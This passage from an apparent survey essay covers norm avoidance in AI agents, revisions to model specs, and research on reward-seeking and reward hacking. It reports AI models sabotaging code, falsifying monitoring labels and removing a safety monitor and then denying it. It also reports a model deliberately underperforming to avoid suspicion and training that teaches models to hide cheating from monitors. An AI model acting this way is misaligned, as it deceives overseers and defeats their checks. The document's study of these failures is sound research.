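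In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. The result provides little evidence about misconduct that nobody has thought to measure, which is where poor generalisation does the most harm.

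### From detailed rules towards judgement

The same concern about unforeseen situations has changed how developers write their norms. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, described the part on refusals as comprehensive, covering every reason for a model to turn down a request. That version also gave default guidance on tone and formatting.

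The October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and the update removes most of the detailed style guidance.

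Much of the older structure remains and would be familiar to a deontic logician. A chain of command settles which instructions prevail, as a priority relation does in a normative system. Firm safety boundaries work like strict rules. Most other rules are defeasible, since users and developers can change them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). By default, for example, the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it may not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

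In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the document requires in hard cases. This matters more for a document based on values than for one based on rules, because a reader can apply "never reveal a password" without an example but needs one to see how "care" weighs against honesty. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, and is exploring new ways to teach them its values.

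### Norms during long tasks

An agent that works for hours has many more chances to break a norm than a chatbot does, and some norms will get in the way of finishing its task. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. These cases show that norm training still fails in capable models, but not how often it fails.

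An agent's compliance can also depend on whether its information is correct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the setup had connected them to the internet. Hacking a company's server is a serious offence, but the models had been told that their targets were simulated, which would have made hacking them part of the test. A logical filter would have made the same mistake if the targets had been wrongly labelled as simulated.

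Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about these particular break-ins, but only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, so the total isn't a fair denominator for a failure rate.

### What logic could guarantee and language cannot

Written principles can apply to far more situations than formulas. A formula can use only labels that somebody has listed in advance, and nobody could list labels for everything that might come up in a company's email. A language model can recognise without such a list that mentioning Kyle's affair at the right moment is blackmail. It can also work with terms such as "reasonable care", which the designers of the traffic filters had to replace with numbers or leave out.

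However, nobody can check in advance whether a language model will comply. The filter for vessels at sea came with a proof, but language models have only test results. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 3,000 violations. The 0.3% limit applies only to tasks like those in the test.

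Graders also add uncertainty because they can misapply a norm, whereas a theorem prover applies the norm it is given correctly, even if that norm is badly written. When Kutasov and colleagues used Claude's existing preference model to select good answers to the dilemmas, the results were worse than with a simple check for misconduct, probably because the preference model had the same blind spot as Claude.

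A language model's explanations are also less dependable than the normative supervisor's log, which identifies the rules that led to a prohibition. The model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models need less written reasoning, it becomes harder to verify a method that teaches them to write out their reasoning about norms.

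For some norms, a developer can train the model and also enforce the norm with a separate program. "Never send customer data outside the company" is precise enough for a program to check every message before it leaves, regardless of what the model has learned. That program can fail only if it misidentifies the data or the recipient. A program can't check norms about honesty or care this way, so the developer has to rely on training and on tests that don't resemble the training.

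## When do agents keep the wording of a norm and defeat its purpose?

A delivery robot that may cross the closed park only when carrying medicine could learn to buy a packet of aspirin every morning so that it can cross with its ordinary parcels. Because it never breaks the rule, penalties and filters triggered by violations would not stop it. An agent has an incentive to learn such tricks when it can trigger an exception itself and gains from what the exception allows. Training can also teach language models to do whatever earns a high score from their grader, regardless of the norm's purpose.

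### Avoidance, violation and exception

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call such tricks norm avoidance. In a later thesis, Alcaraz gives a definition that can be computed. A norm is "defeated" when an exception switches it off. An agent avoids the norm if it then does what the norm would have forbidden, unless it has one of two excuses:

1. Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and no route to the goal complies with it.
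2. The norm was defeated on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant route would have left it in force.

As printed, the definition requires both excuses. Under that reading, a car would be wrong to drive on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the only road. The thesis treats this behaviour as correct, so one excuse must be enough.

Suppose a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. If it speeds while on time, it violates the norm. If an accident delays it and it speeds to catch up, it uses the exception legitimately. If it waits at a stop to become late and then speeds, it avoids the norm. The tram is late and speeding in both of the last two cases, so a sensor that records only speed and lateness can't distinguish them.

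A related problem is reward hacking, which *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. The merchant that stayed among bandits to keep collecting compliance rewards was reward hacking, and no exception was involved. The tram, by contrast, does its job well and has no recorded violations. Alcaraz treats the two problems as separate but says they can occur together. They are hard to tell apart when norms reach the agent as rewards, because a count of violations is an imperfect proxy for what the norm is meant to achieve. Designers can still use the distinction to decide whether to repair the scoring or the norm.

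### The tram that makes itself late

The tram is one of the thesis's test problems. To see why it waits, suppose it earns 1 point per passenger and 20 points for reaching the next stop on schedule. Ten passengers are at the stop at departure time, and five more arrive if it waits.

| Plan | Points | Exceeds the limit | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, keep to the limit | 10 + 20 = 30 | no | 0 |
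| Leave on time, speed | 10 + 20 = 30 | yes | 1 |
| Wait, keep to the limit | 15 + 0 = 15 | no | 0 |
| Wait, then speed | 15 + 20 = 35 | yes | 0 |

The last plan earns the most points, and raising the penalty for violations doesn't lower its score because it contains none. A strict ranking fails for the same reason, since three plans tie at zero violations and the tram picks the one with the most points. The taxi that waited until evening, when an exception lifted the speed limit, had learned the same workaround under a strict ranking.

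Penalising all speeding would stop the tram from exploiting the exception, but a tram delayed by an accident could then never catch up. The agent therefore has to learn who caused the delay.

### Holding the agent responsible

Alcaraz splits the violation signal into two parts. $C$ is −1 when the agent fails to do what the norm requires, whether or not an exception applies, and $D$ is −1 when the norm is defeated. Both are otherwise 0. A violation is then

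$$V = \min(0,\; C - D)$$

For the tram that waits and then speeds, both $C$ and $D$ are −1, so $V$ is 0.

The agent learns separate Q-values for each signal. The Q-values for $D$ record the worst value along the way instead of the total, because a norm can stay defeated for many steps and a total would make a longer journey look more blameworthy than a short one. An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if another available action had a better Q-value for $D$ than the one it chose. At the tram stop, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has −1, so a tram that waits is responsible for its own lateness and stores that fact for later decisions.

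The thesis proposes three ways to use this, each a strict ranking of objectives:

- Lex first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward. The tram leaves on time, because waiting and speeding now counts against it at the second level.
- Lex-C inserts two more objectives before reward. The agent tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, and then to comply as far as it can even with norms that somebody else defeated.
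- Lex-O works like Lex-C but forgives the agent for defeating a norm in lawful pursuit of another goal. The step must have been the best one for that goal, with no violations and no expected non-compliance with norms the agent had defeated.

Lex needs the least preparation. For the other two, someone has to specify which transitions reach a goal.

### Six test cases

The test problems vary whether the agent or an outside cause defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether there is a second goal whose pursuit would defeat the norm. Of the eight combinations, Alcaraz drops the two in which an outside cause has already defeated the norm and a second goal would defeat it again.

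Two cases involve a car that may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. Two more involve a household energy agent that may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than it needs from a shared pool. The agent can deliberately draw slightly too little from the pool, then buy cheap grid power and store it until prices rise. The last two cases involve the tram.

| Case | Norm defeated by | Compliant route | Second goal | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
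|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, blocked road, no detour | outside cause | no | no | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Car, blocked road, detour | outside cause | yes | no | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
| Energy agent draws too little | agent | no | no | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| Energy agent shares with neighbours | agent | no | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |
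| Tram waits for passengers | agent | yes | no | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| Tram waits at a very busy stop | agent | yes | yes | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

In the second case, Lex drives on the pavement although a longer legal route exists. It didn't block the road, so its ranking doesn't favour the detour. Lex-C takes the detour because it ranks compliance above reward.

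In the fourth case, one of the agent's goals is to share energy with its neighbours, but doing so leaves it with too little. Lex and Lex-C share the energy but then refuse to buy more, because they caused the shortage. Lex-O does buy more. Alcaraz thinks the agent should reach both goals, but accepts that someone who disagrees could prefer Lex-C, which would then get every case right.

Lex-O's leniency could become a loophole. If giving away a tiny amount of energy counts as helping the neighbours, the agent can use the gift to justify a purchase it already preferred. The busy tram stop case is less open to this because the tram can make up the delay while keeping to the limit, by shortening its next stop.

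The reward-only agent is a weak comparison because it has no information about norms and violates them outright in three of the cases. The agent most likely to practise avoidance, one that minimises violations and then maximises reward, is missing from the table. By the arithmetic above, such an agent would make the tram late, and in the third case it would draw too little energy whenever buying increased its reward.

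The cases are also tiny and contain no chance events, and both the methods and the correct answers are based on the same idea of avoidance. The responsibility test would work less well in real settings. If one street carries a 1% risk of delay and another 2%, a tram that takes the second is responsible under the definition, so it may not speed even if an accident delays it. For settings with chance events, Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin when the agent ranks its actions. The methods also miss collusion, in which two agents defeat each other's norms so that neither is responsible for its own exception. The thesis concludes that no existing method guarantees that norm avoidance won't occur.

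### Does the agent's intent matter?

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks, while others adopted dogs they had wanted for years. Their conduct looked the same, and only their motives distinguished the people who were avoiding the lockdown rules from those who were not.

Alcaraz's methods replace motive with responsibility, which can be computed but is cruder. The designer can get closer to a trained agent's motive by removing the exception and seeing what the agent would do. In the tram example, waiting without being able to speed afterwards earns 15 points and leaving on time earns 30, so the tram waits only because the exception lets it speed afterwards. If 25 extra passengers turned up instead of five, waiting would earn 35 points even at a lawful speed, and the tram would have a good reason to wait. The responsibility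 test gives the same result in both cases. Lex-O can distinguish them only if the designer has listed serving those passengers as a goal.

One can also seriously argue that none of this is misconduct, because exceptions are part of the law and people routinely plan around them. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its centre but exempts electric ones. A courier who buys an electric van has deliberately triggered an exception, although a road around the centre was available, so under Alcaraz's definition the courier has avoided the norm. Yet the town may have written the exception to get people to buy electric vans. If it had banned only petrol and diesel vehicles instead, the same journeys would be allowed, but the courier would count as complying.

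Alcaraz replies that people have a right to adopt a dog for whatever reason they like, while artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally as well as permissibly. That is a good reason to hold the tram to the purpose of its speed limit, but it is less persuasive when an agent acts for a person who has such rights. A booking agent that refused to use a lawful discount because its owner had planned to qualify for it would take a choice away from the owner.

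I think agents should be bound by a norm's purpose when its exception is meant for misfortune, such as a late tram or a blocked road. When the exception is an incentive, agents should be free to seek it. The norm's logical form doesn't show which kind of exception it contains, so whoever writes the norm has to specify this.

The thesis also assumes that artificial agents can't have insincere or instrumental intentions. That is true of a table of Q-values but doubtful for language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has documented a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

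### Training a model to please its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, study reward-seeking, which they define as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a model can seek reward and still behave as intended, though for the wrong reason. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig its software tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice.

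Such a model is hard to detect, because it acts just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
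3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

Putting the claims in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish a coding job only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

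| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model loyal to the leadership would show the opposite pattern, because the documents always gave the leadership the opposite preference. The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 points during training. The late snapshot was also more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded. If the model guessed the purpose of an ordinary honesty test, the test could therefore have ranked the two snapshots in the wrong order.

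The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned harmless style choices such as quotation marks. Later snapshots were more likely to follow the grader's preference over that of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, behaviour changed little over training, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more suggestible. In another test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

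These results don't show that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the method to test the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The o3 snapshots also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy, training on a wider range of situations, would remove the tendency, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly gets full reward in the new situations too.

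### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

More varied training could even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

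An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each environment, the model's expected reward is

$$J = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where $p$ is the probability that it reasons about reward, $s_R$ is what it earns when it does, and $s_L$ is what it earns from skills specific to that environment. Training raises $p$ wherever $s_R$ exceeds $s_L$, and it also improves both skills.

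Suppose there are 1,000 training steps. With one environment, the local skill is trained for all 1,000. With 100 environments, each local skill is trained for 10, but reasoning about reward still benefits from all 1,000 if it carries over perfectly between environments. In the toy model, a habit that starts out rarer needs more environments before it becomes dominant. According to the post, several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking.

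The argument applies to anything that carries over between tasks. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic carries over too, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. A habit of respecting norms might also carry over, provided that it earns as much reward as pleasing the grader. An agent that avoids norms or games its grader will often earn more, so the outcome depends on how well the rewards track the norms.

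How quickly an agent learns to evade a norm also depends on how often it does so at the start. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch in the group-based training method GRPO strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage in reward. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts is therefore strengthened a twentieth as much as one with the same advantage that appears in 20%. The report predicted changes in behaviour more accurately from both quantities than from frequency alone. Developers could use both to look for forms of norm avoidance that earn above-average reward while they are still rare.

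### When the norm arrives as a reward

Like a driver who obeys the speed limit to avoid a fine, a reward-seeking model follows a norm when somebody may be checking. Raising the penalty gives the model more reason to comply when it may be observed, but doesn't change what it does when it believes the grader is absent or rewards something else.

Penalising an agent for cheating can also teach it to hide the cheating. Hu and colleagues explain that when a monitor penalises the cheating it detects, training can reinforce the cheating it misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, adds no penalty. When the monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a designated set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this prevented both the hacks the monitor could detect and those it could not, while the model still learned the task. They tested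 only small models and simple monitors. To use the method against norm avoidance, developers would need a monitor that can detect at least some of it.
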